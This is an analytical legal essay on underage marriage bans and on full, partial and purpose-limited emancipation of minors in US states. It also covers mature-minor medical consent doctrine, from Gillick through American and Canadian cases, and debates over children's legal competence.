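The most widely cited national figures come from Unchained At Last, a group that campaigns to end marriage before 18. A 2021 study found that nearly 300,000 minors married between 2000 and 2018. RadarOnline's *What Problem Are We Trying to Solve?* (2026) gives the group's later estimate, 314,154 for 2000 to 2021. If both figures use the same method, the three extra years added perhaps 15,000 to 20,000 in total, compared with an average of nearly 16,000 a year before that. This fits the report in The 19th (2023) that the number had fallen almost every year since 2000.

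These totals combine official records with estimates. Ohio's share, 5,036 marriages from 2000 to 2021, comes from state health department data. California's share is much less certain because the state did not require anyone to track minors' marriages before 2019. The California Catholic Conference (2026), which supported the ban, put it at an estimated 23,588 between 2000 and 2018. The Conference also cited census data showing more than 8,000 children entering marriage in the state each year. The two figures cannot measure the same thing, because 8,000 a year would total over 150,000 in that period. The census figure probably reflects how people describe themselves in surveys, which would include weddings abroad, religious ceremonies without a licence, and mistakes on the form.

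California's State Registrar, who counts marriage certificates, found far fewer:

| Year | Legal marriages involving a minor in California |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 17 |
| 2022 | 9 |
| 2024 | 10 |
| 2025 | 10 |

The early counts could miss marriages because local officials did not have to report a certificate returned without the judge's order. A 2024 law closed this gap. The 2025 figure, the first under the new rule, did not rise. It is probably the best measure of legal marriages in the state, although it excludes ceremonies outside the law. Nine of the ten marriages in 2025 involved seventeen-year-olds, and the two oldest spouses were 22. An audit of the 2019 to 2024 certificates is due in September 2027.

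Marriages before 18 also fell sharply in Ohio, where a 2019 law limited them to seventeen-year-olds with a juvenile court's approval and a spouse no more than four years older. The state averaged about 229 such marriages a year from 2000 to 2021, but Henry reports only 60 in the six years from 2020 to 2025. The number was already falling nationwide, so the law may account for only part of the drop.

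### Emancipation before marriage, then full bans

In 2016, Virginia limited marriage to adults and to sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds whom a court had already emancipated at a special hearing. The Tahirih Justice Center (2025), which campaigns against forced marriage, had promoted the reform. Marriage no longer conferred adult standing, because minors needed that standing to get a licence. News-Press reports that Texas has applied a similar rule since 2017, for emancipated minors aged 16 or older. Tahirih lists New York, Kentucky, Ohio, Georgia and Indiana among the states that followed, though news accounts of Ohio's law mention only the juvenile court's approval.

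This model answers Lowry's complaint because a bride who is already a legal adult can rent a home and file for divorce from the first day of the marriage. A judge also examines her situation before the wedding, but the model is less reliable against coercion. A girl whose parents want the wedding may tell the judge what they have told her to say, and parents who would otherwise resist emancipation have a reason to help with the petition. If the judge is deceived, the girl loses her parents' support before the marriage begins.

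Delaware and New Jersey went further in 2018, becoming the first states to ban marriage under 18 without exception. Two of the states that had required emancipation later did the same, New York in 2021 and Virginia in 2024, according to the list in Unchained At Last's *Unchained started and now leads a growing national movement*. Equality Now's *Legal gaps and enduring harm* (2025) counted 16 states with full bans in August 2025. Oklahoma and California followed in 2026, and Henry's report of November 15, 2026, gives the total as 18. California's ban applies to marriages from January 1, 2027.

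California also considered the intermediate model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 575 (Wahab)* (2024) describes a bill to prohibit marriage for all minors except emancipated ones. Legislators turned the bill into the law that improved the registrar's counts, and the 2026 ban has no exception for emancipated minors. A seventeen-year-old who has a court declaration or is on active duty will count as an adult for most purposes but be unable to marry.

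California's ban on underage marriage does not undo earlier marriages. According to the final text in *AB 1267* (2026), on the legislation-tracking site GovBuddy, a minor who married with a California court's permission before 2027 cannot have the marriage annulled on grounds of age. A later underage marriage is voidable, so the person who married as a minor may choose between annulment and divorce. An earlier version of the bill would have made these marriages void from the start, which would have denied that person the claims to support and property that come with divorce. The legislature did not amend the section that makes marriage a ground for emancipation, and that section still covers minors who married under the old rules.

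### The defence of exceptions

ACLU California Action, the only organisation listed as opposing the 2026 bill, argued that the state already trusts minors with decisions as serious as whether to continue a pregnancy. Marriage could give a pregnant minor emancipation, control of all her medical care and a spouse's benefits, and the bill offered no equivalent. The group also feared that parents set on a wedding would arrange a religious one, with no judge or social worker involved. La and Lathan report that the ACLU, the Children's Law Center and Planned Parenthood all opposed the first attempt at a ban almost ten years earlier. Planned Parenthood dropped its opposition in 2026.

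The argument about emancipation has some merit. A minor who marries does not have to pass the financial test that Jacqueline P., the sixteen-year-old mother in *Bonnie P.*, failed. If one of her parents had agreed to a wedding and a judge had approved it, she would have been emancipated without any increase in income. But her reliance on her boyfriend's family was what worried the Court of Appeal, and marriage would have made that reliance the basis of her adult status. The medical argument is weaker because minors in California can already consent to pregnancy-related care at any age and to several other kinds of treatment from age 12. The loss of spousal benefits is real, but it lasts only until the younger partner turns 18.

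Neither side has much evidence about what California's 2018 safeguards achieved. The Senate committee's staff looked for people who had married as minors under the new procedure but found none to interview. The ACLU wanted to wait for at least two years of verified figures. Supporters replied that a careful interview could not make a child's consent adequate, however few children were involved.

The defence is more traditional in Ohio, where a bill for a full ban on marriage before 18 had stalled by late November 2026. Senate President Rob McColley said he would vote for the bill, but that members of his Republican caucus knew couples who had married before 18 and stayed happily married for decades. He asked what problem it would solve that existing oversight did not. News 5 Cleveland reports that some religious activists want exceptions for teenage pregnancy or for groups with different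 cultural norms, and that several senators do not want to interfere in people's home lives.

Long and happy marriages are evidence that some couples chose well at 17, but not that they needed to marry before 18. Ohio already allows minors to marry only at 17, so a ban would make these couples wait less than a year. Allowing the exception can harm someone in Lowry's position, who may have to stay married to an abuser until she turns 18 and can file for divorce. Ohio could remove that harm by giving every married minor the power to rent, sue and divorce, but it would still have to decide whether a seventeen-year-old who agrees to marry in front of a parent and a judge is free to refuse.

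## The case for freeing minors for named purposes only

Partial emancipation gives a minor some of an adult's powers and leaves the rest of minority in place. Louisiana has one of the plainest versions. Under the current article 366 of its Civil Code, given in the Louisiana Legislature's *Judicial emancipation*, a court may for good cause order the full or limited emancipation of a minor aged 16 or older. Full emancipation confers all the effects of majority except any that other laws withhold, while limited emancipation confers only those "specified in the judgment".

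The Louisiana State Law Institute recommended this change in 2008, and the drafters explained it in comments on the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 265* (2008). A minor with a business may need to contract with suppliers without a parent's help. A judge can give him that power alone and leave him a minor in every other respect. The judge can also limit a power, for example by capping how much the minor may owe or barring him from selling land.

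A minor and parents who agree on limited emancipation can arrange it without a judge. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Limited emancipation by authentic act*, they sign a formal document listing the kinds of transaction the minor may make, and "all other effects of minority shall continue". A minor whose parents refuse to sign cannot use this route.

The 2008 bill also closed a loophole for parents. Louisiana makes parents liable for damage their minor children cause, but a state appeals court had held in *Held v. Wilt* that emancipation before a notary ended this liability, so parents could escape it by signing a document. Under the bill, the document no longer has that effect, and a limited judgment relieves parents of liability only if the judge expressly includes that relief.

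### Acts that still needed a court

Until 2009, Louisiana had an older form of partial emancipation, with the same limits for everyone who received it. Its private law comes from the civil-law tradition of continental Europe, which relies on written codes. The bill reprints the articles it repealed. A father, or in some cases the mother or a guardian, could go to a notary and emancipate a child of 15. The child then had "the power of administration", which meant running his own property, granting leases, collecting income and giving receipts. More serious acts remained restricted:

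- To sell or mortgage land, the minor needed a court's authorisation, on the recommendation of his tutor (the civil-law name for a guardian) or the administrator of his estate.
- He could not take on a debt larger than one year's income.
- He could not give property away during his lifetime, except to a future spouse in a marriage contract.

A minor in trade counted as an adult for anything connected with that trade. If he made commitments beyond the legal limits, he could lose his emancipation altogether.

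The law limited a minor's debts by amount. If a minor with an income of $10,000 a year took out a $6,000 loan, she could not get out of it merely because it was a bad bargain. If she took out two such loans in the same year, each was under the limit but the total was over it, and a judge could reduce what she owed. The judge had to consider her means, the honesty of the people who had dealt with her, and whether the spending had been useful.

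This scheme separated managing property from disposing of it. A sixteen-year-old who had inherited a house could rent it out but could not sell it alone. That is a sensible place to draw the line, because a minor would lose much more by selling the house badly than by losing some months' rent to a bad tenant.

### Illinois, Montana and Texas

Other states leave more to the judge. The table compares the rules for limited orders in Louisiana and three states without its civil-law background.

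| | Louisiana | Illinois | Montana | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | The minor, the parents or guardian, or all of them together | A parent, guardian or next friend, on the minor's behalf | The minor, a parent or the state health department | The minor |
| Minimum age | 16 | 16 | 16 | 17, or 16 if living apart from parents |
| Main test | Good cause | Maturity, and the best interests of minor and family | Best interests, and enough money for the obligations the order creates | Self-support, and best interests |
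| What the judge may release | Any effects of majority named in the judgment | Any rights named in the order | Six listed powers, and others | Any purposes named in the order |
| What stays with the parents | All other effects of minority continue | Whatever the order leaves out | Whatever the order leaves out, though support is uncertain | Not spelled out for limited orders |

Illinois law comes closest to Louisiana's. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Rights and responsibilities of an emancipated minor*, a partially emancipated minor has only the rights and responsibilities listed in the court's order. Even complete emancipation guarantees only the right to make valid contracts, and the judge decides which other rights to add.

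An Illinois petitioner doesn't have to be fully independent. Counsel Stack's *Mature minor* (2026) defines a mature minor as a sixteen- or seventeen-year-old who has shown the ability to manage her own affairs and to live "wholly or partially independent" of her parents. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Purpose and policy*, the minor can also veto the order, so parents cannot use the procedure to get rid of her. Parents had a veto too until 2019, when the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 101-0135* let judges override their objection after a hearing if emancipation would serve the minor's best interests.

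Montana lists the powers. According to the Montana Legislature's *Order of limited emancipation*, the judge may grant one or more of these rights, among others:

- to live without in-house supervision
- to live in housing of the minor's choice
- to receive and spend her own money
- to make contracts and take on debts
- to get medical treatment and see her medical records
- to obtain a licence to operate equipment or perform a service

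The minor must report to the court periodically. The judge may change or revoke the order if the minor materially violates the law, breaks a condition of the order, or no longer benefits from it.

Montana's financial test depends on what the minor asks for. The Montana Legislature's *Petition for limited emancipation* (2025) requires the minor to have enough money to pay for obligations incurred "as a result of limited emancipation". A minor who wants only to consent to her own medical treatment may have to show how she will pay for it, but not that she could pay rent. She must also want the order, have finished high school or be working towards it, and accept counselling if the court thinks it necessary.

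Texas offers limited orders but doesn't lower the entry requirements for them. The Texas Legislature's *Removal of Disabilities of Minority* requires every petitioner to be self-supporting and manage her own finances, even if she wants only a small part of an adult's capacity. A seventeen-year-old who lives at home, depends on her parents for food and wants to sign contracts for a small business probably doesn't qualify. She resembles the minor the Louisiana drafters had in mind, but in Texas she would have to stop depending on her parents before she could ask for a power that has little to do with living alone.

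A Texas parent must also verify the petition, in effect vouching for its contents. A court-appointed lawyer can do it instead if the parent is unavailable or missing. The statute provides no substitute for a parent who is available but refuses, so one hostile parent may be able to stop the case.

### Orders for a single act or treatment

Some states allow even more limited emancipation. According to Justia's survey, a court in Arkansas can authorise a sixteen-year-old to carry on business generally or one particular type of business. In Mississippi and Tennessee, a judge may free a minor to do one specific act. According to the People's Law Library, a Maryland legal information site, the state has no emancipation statute, but its courts recognise partial emancipation for a period of time, for a special purpose such as keeping wages, or from part of the parents' authority.

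Michigan's narrowest form of emancipation covers only medical consent. The Michigan Legislature's *MCL 722.4* treats a minor in prison as emancipated so that he can consent to his own preventive, medical, dental or mental health care, including surgery. It excludes vasectomies and any other procedure related to reproduction. Michigan Legal Help's *What Is Emancipation?* explains that the rule applies when the prison cannot quickly find a parent, and that the minor doesn't have to petition a court.

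A similar rule covers minors in police custody who need emergency treatment or care short of surgery. Their emancipation ends when the treatment ends or the police release them, whichever comes first. The minor or the parent must still pay the bill. A boy with an infected tooth can therefore be emancipated for only a few hours, with no change in where he may live or who must support him.

This may not really be emancipation. The boy gains one power because his parents are hard to reach, and nobody has judged him mature. A statute that simply let minors in custody consent to treatment would have the same result. Michigan's wording matters mainly because it shows how little people can learn from the word "emancipation" about what a minor may do.

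### Why grant less than everything

A limited order is attractive mainly because it can match what the minor needs. Dominique Moceanu won an Olympic gold medal in gymnastics in 1996 and later sued her parents for emancipation. *Having Their Cake and Eating It Too?*, a comment in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, reports that she complained they had squandered her fortune and failed to give her a normal childhood. A court granted her request. An order giving her control of her own earnings would have dealt with the money without requiring her to take over every other part of her life. It would not have addressed her complaint about her childhood, and she may well have wanted to leave anyway.

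The comment argues that several states' laws could allow minors to be emancipated for some purposes but not others. It treats *Diamond v. Diamond*, the New Mexico case in which an emancipated minor kept her right to parental support, as an example of what other states could do.

A narrower order can also require less proof. In *Bonnie P.*, Jacqueline lost her declaration because her parents had not accepted her move and she could not support herself. In Montana, she could have asked only for the right to choose where she lived. A Montana judge does not have to find that the parents consented, and she would have had few expenses while living rent-free with her boyfriend's family. She would still have had to persuade the judge that staying in that household was good for her, which was doubtful after her boyfriend's arrest.

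The second advantage is that the minor remains protected outside the named powers. If a Louisiana judge frees a minor only to buy stock for her shop, the ordinary rules of minority still apply if she takes out a car loan. Her parents also keep their other duties, presumably including support, because the 2008 bill requires a limited judgment to state that she "retains all other effects of minority".

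Montana gives minors less assurance. Its statute on limited orders doesn't mention parental support, but Montana Legal Services Association (2018) warns in a leaflet for minors that "your parents no longer have to support you" after emancipation. The Montana Supreme Court (2000) likened limited emancipation to "severing parental rights" when it ruled that appeals in these cases did not have to go through mediation first. That ruling was about procedure and did not decide whether parents must keep supporting the minor. But legal aid lawyers have presumably seen how these orders work, and a minor who took their leaflet seriously would hesitate to ask for even one power.

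This is a serious weakness, since continued support is much of what makes partial emancipation safer. A legislature can fix it by adding a sentence to the statute. In Michigan, according to Michigan Legal Help, parents must still support a child even after an ordinary court order of emancipation, although they don't have to pay debts the child takes on afterwards.

Supporters can also argue that a mistaken limited order does less damage than a mistaken full one. If a judge overestimates a minor's ability to make medical decisions, the minor may choose a bad treatment but cannot sign a ruinous lease. Montana's periodic reports give the court a chance to notice problems. Louisiana's drafters pointed out that a judge could turn a full emancipation into a limited one, which is gentler than returning the minor to complete dependence.

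How much this helps depends on which power the judge grants. The power to borrow is just one item on Montana's list, but it can leave a seventeen-year-old with debts that last well into adulthood. In Louisiana, ending the order does not cancel such debts, because earlier transactions remain valid after a later change. A ceiling on the amount a minor can owe probably protects against debt better than a short list of powers does. The old Louisiana code had such a ceiling, and judges there may still write one into an order.

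### What landlords, banks and doctors have to read

Anyone who deals with a partially emancipated minor must check which powers the order grants. A Montana order, for example, might grant the right to choose housing but not the right to make contracts. A landlord who reads only the word "emancipated" may rent the minor a flat and later discover that she can back out of the lease, because the order lets her live there without giving her the capacity to bind herself to the rent.

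Montana doctors face a similar problem. Under the state's health-consent law, set out in Counsel Stack's *Definitions* (2026), a limited order makes a minor "emancipated" for medical purposes only if it grants the right to consent to treatment, so a clinic would need to check the order for that right. It could sometimes skip this check, because the law also covers minors who are or have been married, and those who live apart from their parents and support themselves.

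The Texas statute describes the effect of removing a minor's disabilities for general purposes but not for limited ones, so a bank presented with a limited order can rely only on its wording. An order covering "business contracts" might or might not include a loan for a van that the minor also drives to school. The bank can pay a lawyer to interpret the order or refuse the loan.

UpCounsel's *can a minor enter into a legal contract*, a guide from a legal services company, tells businesses to read the order and not to rely on the word "emancipated" alone. The advice is sound, but the guide doesn't show how often businesses follow it or refuse the minor instead. The statutes clearly create a burden, but its size is much harder to determine.

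Public land records solve only part of the problem, because a lawyer handling a house sale will search them but a clinic receptionist will not. The 2008 Louisiana bill requires clerks to record emancipation judgments in the parish conveyance records. Texas lets a minor from another state file an emancipation order in a county's deed records and then rely on it there, subject to its terms.

Standard limits would help more. Under Louisiana's old code, anyone buying land from a partially emancipated minor knew that the sale needed court authorisation, without reading the minor's order. Lenders had a harder time because they needed to know the minor's income and how much she had already borrowed that year. The modern law fits each minor better, but lenders can no longer rely on one set of limits for all of them.

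A legislature could keep most of the flexibility by giving judges a short, fixed list of powers to choose from. Montana comes close with its list of six powers, but judges may add others in their own words. The problem is also smaller when only one institution needs to know. A doctor in a Michigan prison can see that the patient is a prisoner, and prison staff know whether they have reached a parent.

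So the objection is strong against orders that a judge drafts from scratch, and much weaker against a fixed list of powers. It gives landlords and banks a good reason to prefer a single adult status, but a minor who only needs to see a doctor should not have to give up parental support to make a landlord's paperwork easier.

### Homeless minors in Illinois

States publish little about how many limited orders their courts grant. Some evidence on one use of these orders comes from Illinois, where the legislature required annual reports on homeless minors and transitional housing, which combines temporary shelter with help towards independence.

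Illinois first tried a very narrow form of partial emancipation. From 2003 to 2017, a homeless sixteen- or seventeen-year-old could petition for the power to consent to shelter and services from one named housing programme and the agencies it referred her to. Her petition had to name a programme willing to take her, and an agency must already have tried to reunite her with her family. The judge then had to grant the order immediately, without a full hearing unless a parent asked for one. According to Justia's copy of the old statute, the aim was to avoid "the delay or difficulty of first holding a hearing".

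The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 100-0162*, in force since January 2018, removed even this court petition and gave eligible homeless minors the legal capacity to consent to transitional housing themselves. Chicago Coalition for the Homeless' *Homeless Youth Consent to Transitional Housing* (2017) lists the conditions that apply when a minor's parents have not consented. A youth agency must have tried and failed to reunite the family, the child-welfare department must not have opened an abuse or neglect case, and someone must have made reasonable efforts to notify the parents. The housing programme must also assess the minor and have room for her.

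The Illinois Department of Human Services' *Youth Transitional Living Housing Program Report* (2023) found that only two agencies had ever held the licence needed to run the programme. Neither had served an emancipated or partially emancipated minor under it, and both had let their licences lapse. One former provider told the department that it received too few referrals and that separate sleeping quarters and services made the programme too expensive.

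Homeless minors may still have had a use for the power. The department cited a national estimate that about 700,000 minors experience some form of homelessness in a year. Abolishing the petition removed a legal obstacle, but minors could not use the power without a place in a licensed programme, and there were too few places. The reports did not cover minors who aren't homeless, so they don't show how often Illinois judges grant them partial emancipation.

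Official guidance does not reflect the change either. The Cook County court's website still lists homelessness as a ground for emancipation. The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services' *Authorization to House Homeless Youth*, part of the state's licensing rules, still refers to minors who have petitioned for emancipation or become partially emancipated. A new provider who followed that rule could send a homeless sixteen-year-old to court for an order she no longer needs.

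## The case for granting powers without emancipation

A homeless sixteen-year-old in Illinois no longer needs a court to emancipate her, even partially, before she can agree to a place in transitional housing. The legislature gave minors the power to make that decision, and the rest of her legal position stays the same. Courts and legislatures have most often granted minors this kind of single power for medical treatment. Supporters of this approach think a minor who can handle a particular decision should be free to make it, whether or not she could pay her own rent.

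### Gillick

In 1980, Britain's health department told doctors that in exceptional cases they could prescribe contraceptives to a girl under 16 without her parents' knowledge. Victoria Gillick, a Catholic mother with five daughters under 16, asked her local health authority to promise not to treat them without her consent. The authority refused, and she went to court. In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against her three to two.

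A 1969 statute already let sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds consent to treatment, so the judges had to decide whether anyone younger could. Lord Scarman reasoned that parents have rights over a child because they have duties to her, and that those rights give way once she has enough understanding and intelligence to make up her own mind on the matter. For contraception, he required the girl to understand not only the doctor's advice but also the moral and family questions, the risks to her health and the emotional effects of pregnancy.

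The test covers one decision at a time. A doctor who finds that a fourteen-year-old understands enough to consent to having a broken wrist set must assess her understanding again before relying on her consent to cancer treatment. Even Lord Templeman, who dissented because he thought no girl under 16 was mature enough to decide about contraception, accepted that an intelligent fifteen-year-old could consent to having her tonsils out.

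Lord Fraser, in the majority, gave doctors a more cautious checklist. The girl must understand the advice, and the doctor must have failed to persuade her to involve her parents. She must be likely to have sex with or without contraception, her health must be likely to suffer without contraception, and treatment must be in her best interests. Scarman's reasoning gives a girl who understands enough the right to decide, while Fraser's lets the doctor go ahead only if the doctor also thinks treatment is good for her.

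Later judges limited the power to accepting treatment. In two cases, in 1991 and 1992, the English Court of Appeal held that a court may order treatment for a minor who refuses it, even if she is competent. One of the patients was a sixteen-year-old with anorexia.

### Mature minors in North America

American and Canadian courts reached a similar position through the mature minor doctrine, which lets a sufficiently mature minor make a medical decision without being emancipated. In *Smith v. Seibly* (1967), Albert Smith, a married father with a progressive muscle disease, had asked for a vasectomy at 18, when the age of majority in Washington State was 21. He later sued the doctor who performed it, claiming he had been too young to consent. The state's supreme court rejected the claim after weighing his intelligence, maturity, experience, economic independence and freedom from parental control.

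The last two factors have little to do with understanding a vasectomy. They resemble the tests for emancipation, which Smith would probably have passed as well. The doctrine matters more for a minor who lives at home and depends on her parents. The Tennessee Supreme Court covered such minors in 1987 by presuming that children from 7 to 13 lacked the maturity to consent and that those 14 and over had it. Either presumption could be disproved.

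Refusing life-saving treatment is a harder case. In 1989, the Illinois Supreme Court considered a seventeen-year-old Jehovah's Witness with leukaemia who refused blood transfusions. It held that a minor may refuse treatment if there is clear and convincing evidence that she is mature enough, though the state's interests could still outweigh her choice. Her mother supported her, but the court said a parent's opposition would have counted heavily against the refusal, so this power depends partly on whether the parents agree.

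The Supreme Court of Canada considered the same question in *A.C. v. Manitoba* (2009), about a fourteen-year-old who had refused a transfusion. Justice Abella, for the majority, wrote that people under 16 must have the chance to show that they are mature enough to decide, and that a judge should respect the views of those who succeed. Justice Binnie dissented, arguing that a young person with the capacity to decide should make the decision herself and not merely contribute to a judge's view of her best interests.

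### Parental consent before the 1960s

These decisions may be less of a modern departure than they look. In *For Their Benefit*, a *California Law Review* article, Cahn, Eichner and Ziegler (2026) argue that the old law was much less uniform than a rule that parents decide would suggest. They accept that parents generally made the decisions, but when a minor had acted alone, common-law courts often asked whether the arrangement benefited him, and some enforced it if it did.

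One of the main examples is *United States v. Bainbridge* (1816). Robert Treadwell, aged 20, had joined the navy without his father's consent and then deserted. Justice Joseph Story accepted that a father had a right to his child's custody and labour, but said that parents were given custody for the child's "maintenance, protection, and education". A minor of reasonable discretion could therefore bind himself to a contract that was good for him and for the public, such as enlistment in the navy, which offered pay and prize money. Four years earlier, Pennsylvania judges had reasoned similarly about a seventeen-year-old whose mother had not agreed to his enlistment.

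Marriage followed the same pattern. The common law let boys marry from 14 and girls from 12 without a parent's consent, although some state statutes required it. The army differed from the navy because Congress had set the army's age for enlisting without consent at 21.

The naval cases are awkward evidence that the power to contract gives a minor freedom. Both young men were trying to leave the navy, and the finding that they could bind themselves by contract exposed them to punishment for desertion. The judges may have considered the contracts beneficial, but the power to make them mostly helped the navy.

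The medical cases are closer to the modern question. In *Bakker v. Welsh*, a seventeen-year-old Michigan farm boy travelled to Grand Rapids, where he, his aunt and his adult sisters agreed to an operation on a suspected tumour. He died from the chloroform. The father sued because nobody had asked for his consent, and lost. The court described the patient as "a young fellow almost grown into manhood" and saw no sign that the father had objected to his son seeing a doctor. In 1912, the same court rejected a claim over the emergency amputation of a fifteen-year-old's foot.

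Texas courts reached the opposite result when an eleven-year-old died at the start of an operation to which her adult sister had agreed. A federal appeals court did the same in *Bonner v. Moran* (1941), which concerned a fifteen-year-old who gave skin for grafts to his badly burned cousin and spent two months in hospital. The court required a parent's consent for such a complicated procedure, but admitted that the question had apparently never come up in most states.

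According to *For Their Benefit*, hospitals began to demand proof of parental consent, except in emergencies, only after public alarm about juvenile delinquency in the 1940s and 1950s, although the common law had barely changed. Other accounts date the wider change in attitudes earlier. The ALI Adviser traces the view that all minors lack the capacity to decide to the early twentieth century, and Marks, in *Detours on the Road to Maturity* (1975), finds new controls over young people from about 1870. These dates are compatible, since a general belief that minors are incompetent could have existed for decades before hospitals acted on it.

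Marks also shows that much of the earlier flexibility in the age of maturity came from fathers' power to choose it. When creditors argued that a fourteen-year-old Vermont boy was too young to be emancipated and keep his wages, the court refused to question his father's decision.

The history is still in dispute. *Parents and Medical Consent*, a student note from Notre Dame, argues that it shows parents keep broad authority over any treatment the state permits. Cahn, Eichner and Ziegler concede that few of the old cases involved an open conflict between parent and child. Their evidence shows that courts had no uniform rule requiring parental consent, but it is much weaker evidence of who would have won if Stephen Bakker had wanted the operation and his father had forbidden it.

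### Statutes for named kinds of care

In the 1960s, the hospitals' rule became an obstacle to treating an epidemic of gonorrhoea. Cases among Connecticut teenagers rose by 30 percent in 1967 alone, and doctors hesitated to treat minors without a parent's approval. Iowa's health commissioner told legislators that teenagers stayed away because they were afraid their parents would find out. By 1971, 29 states let minors consent to treatment for sexually transmitted infections, but only seven let them consent to birth control.

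These statutes apply regardless of a minor's maturity. A fifteen-year-old with gonorrhoea is no more mature than one with a broken arm, but she is more likely to go untreated if her mother has to sign a form. Other statutes set a general age for medical consent. Alabama raised its age from 14 to 16 in October 2025, and South Carolina lets minors consent from 16 to most treatment other than operations. A receptionist can apply such a rule by checking a date of birth, which is much easier than assessing a minor's understanding under *Gillick*.

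Cahn, Eichner and Ziegler try to use this history to develop a method for legislators. They would normally involve parents, who tend to know their children best and to have better judgment than their children. But they regard parental involvement as a means of protecting the child, so they make two exceptions.

One reason to grant a minor a power without emancipation is to avoid harm. This reason applies if requiring a parent's consent would deter many minors from getting something they need, going without it is far riskier than having it, and the minor has a basic understanding of what she is agreeing to. Treatment for gonorrhoea easily meets these conditions.

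The other exception protects autonomy in decisions that are central to a minor's body and future and cannot wait until she is 18. Parents may refuse to allow a tattoo because she can get one later. Whether to refuse treatment for leukaemia must be decided sooner, but refusal could kill her, so the proposal would leave that decision only to minors mature enough to make it. Legislators should look for ways to give other minors some say.

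The paper argues that abortion meets both exceptions. It cites a study of Texas's parental notification law, which found that the abortion rate fell, relative to the rate for 18-year-olds, by 11 percent at age 15, 20 percent at 16 and 16 percent at 17. This is evidence that the law reduced abortions, but it cannot show which girls were blocked and which changed their minds after talking to a parent. The paper's evidence on the harm of being denied an abortion comes partly from a study of adult women. Its position on puberty blockers and hormones for transgender minors is more cautious. Because the long-term evidence is uncertain, it proposes involving parents in assessing the treatment, with a waiver for minors who have good reason to fear their parents.

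States don't currently follow any such method. Grossman, in *Who Decides?* (2025), points out that states typically let parents grant or withhold consent to a minor's abortion, while some deny parents the power to consent to a minor's gender-affirming care. If parents' authority were the guiding principle, it should count in both cases.

Legislators may also have less freedom to give minors these powers than they had before March 2026. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Parental Rights Not to Have School Hide Child's Social Gender Transition* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court found in *Mirabelli v. Bonta* that California violated parents' rights by barring schools from telling them about a child's gender transition without the child's consent. The ruling was interim and concerned a dispute between parents and the state, but California's policy resembled confidential medical care in giving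 children a veto over what their parents could learn.

### Reversing the presumption

All these rules are exceptions to a presumption that minors cannot decide for themselves. Hillary Rodham, later Hillary Clinton, proposed reversing that presumption in "Children Under the Law" (1973), an essay in the *Harvard Educational Review*. According to Garry Wills's 1992 summary in *The New York Review of Books*, she saw no sense in treating a person as incompetent until a birthday and fully competent the next morning, and courts had coped by adding exceptions as problems arose. Rodham admitted that nobody could draw up a scale of growing competence to fit every child. She wanted the law to presume competence instead and list the exceptions, which would be simpler because the clearest cases of incompetence, such as infancy, are easier to identify.

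Rodham's presumption would change more than medical consent. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school, and only Justice Douglas gave separate weight to the children's interests. Under the presumption, every justice would have had to consider those interests. Student editors would gain more control over their newspapers but would also be more exposed to defamation claims. In a later essay, Rodham argued that a child who is never given responsibility has little chance of becoming a responsible adult.

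She did not think small children could look after their own interests. In a passage reposted as *Children's rights under the law* (1973), she wrote that young children would always need others to represent them politically. She worried that those representatives had institutional and professional goals of their own.

John Holt, an American teacher and critic of schools, went much further in *Escape from Childhood* (1974). He wanted to let young people of any age take on adult rights and duties if they wished, including the rights to vote, work, own property, sign contracts and live away from home. A child would not have to take them all at once, so a ten-year-old could start earning wages and leave voting for later. Holt's only test was whether the child wanted the right, so no judge or doctor would have to assess her maturity.

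The philosophers Joel Anderson and Rutger Claassen question whether ability should settle which powers a minor gets. Their article "Sailing Alone" (2012) discusses Laura Dekker, a Dutch girl who announced at 13 that she would sail around the world alone. A court put her under the supervision of child-protection authorities, then let her go the following year, and she completed the voyage at 16. Anderson and Claassen treat childhood as a regime that a society organises, not simply as a period before certain abilities appear. On this view, proof that Dekker could sail as well as an adult is not enough, because the decision also depends on what her society wants childhood to protect. The view also offers little support for a single status, since a society that organises childhood can choose to grant powers one at a time.

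### The reply for a general status

Fitzgerald's *Maturity, Difference, and Mystery* (1994) describes critics who agree that age limits are arbitrary but think the alternatives are unworkable or too dangerous. Two cases illustrate the complaint about workability. In 2015, the Connecticut Supreme Court upheld an order forcing chemotherapy on Cassandra C., a 17-year-old with lymphoma, because she had not shown that she was mature. The Illinois patient of 1989 was also 17 and had refused treatment that could have saved her life. The facts differed, and Cassandra had run away after agreeing to treatment, so both courts may have been right. But neither girl could have known beforehand whether a judge would find her mature.

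Hearings also take time. States that require parental consent for a minor's abortion have often let her ask a judge instead, and *For Their Benefit* criticises this procedure because the delay can push her past the legal limit. Fixed ages for particular decisions avoid most of these problems. These ages are still arbitrary, but no more so than a general age of 18, and a legislature can choose a different age for vaccination than for surgery.

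The objection about danger is harder to answer, because some protections work only if the minor cannot give them up. A fifteen-year-old who signs a car loan can back out by proving her age. If the law presumed her competent, she would have to prove she had not understood the loan, probably with a lawyer she could not afford. Dealers would ask every young customer to sign a statement that she understood. Limits on working hours would fail similarly if an employer could offer the night shift only to teenagers who waived them. Hafen (1976) warned against "abandoning youth to their 'rights'" in the subtitle of *Children's Liberation and the New Egalitarianism*, and Fitzgerald places him among those who defend parental authority for the child's own sake.

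Lord Brandon's dissent in *Gillick* made the most extreme version of this argument. Sex with a girl under 16 was a crime whether or not she agreed, so he thought neither she nor her parents could authorise a doctor to make it easier. The majority replied on practical grounds that refusing contraception might not prevent the sex, and the girl might become pregnant.

This objection defeats Holt's proposal and seriously weakens Rodham's where money is involved. It has less force against a statute on medical consent. A minor who can agree to antibiotics keeps all her protections against lenders and employers, and nobody can use her new power to hold her to a bad bargain. The objection supports fixed rules for contracts and work, but those rules don't have to use the same age as the rule for seeing a doctor.

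### What the minor still needs from her parents

A minor who can legally consent to medical care may still be unable to pay for it. California's old statute on care for pregnant minors partly addressed this by barring the patient from backing out of her contract for treatment, so that a hospital could rely on it, but she still had to find the money. A minor on her parents' insurance may also lose her privacy when the insurer sends them a statement. When the District of Columbia let children consent to vaccines, it tried to prevent this by having doctors bill insurers without telling the parents, but a federal judge blocked the law in 2022.

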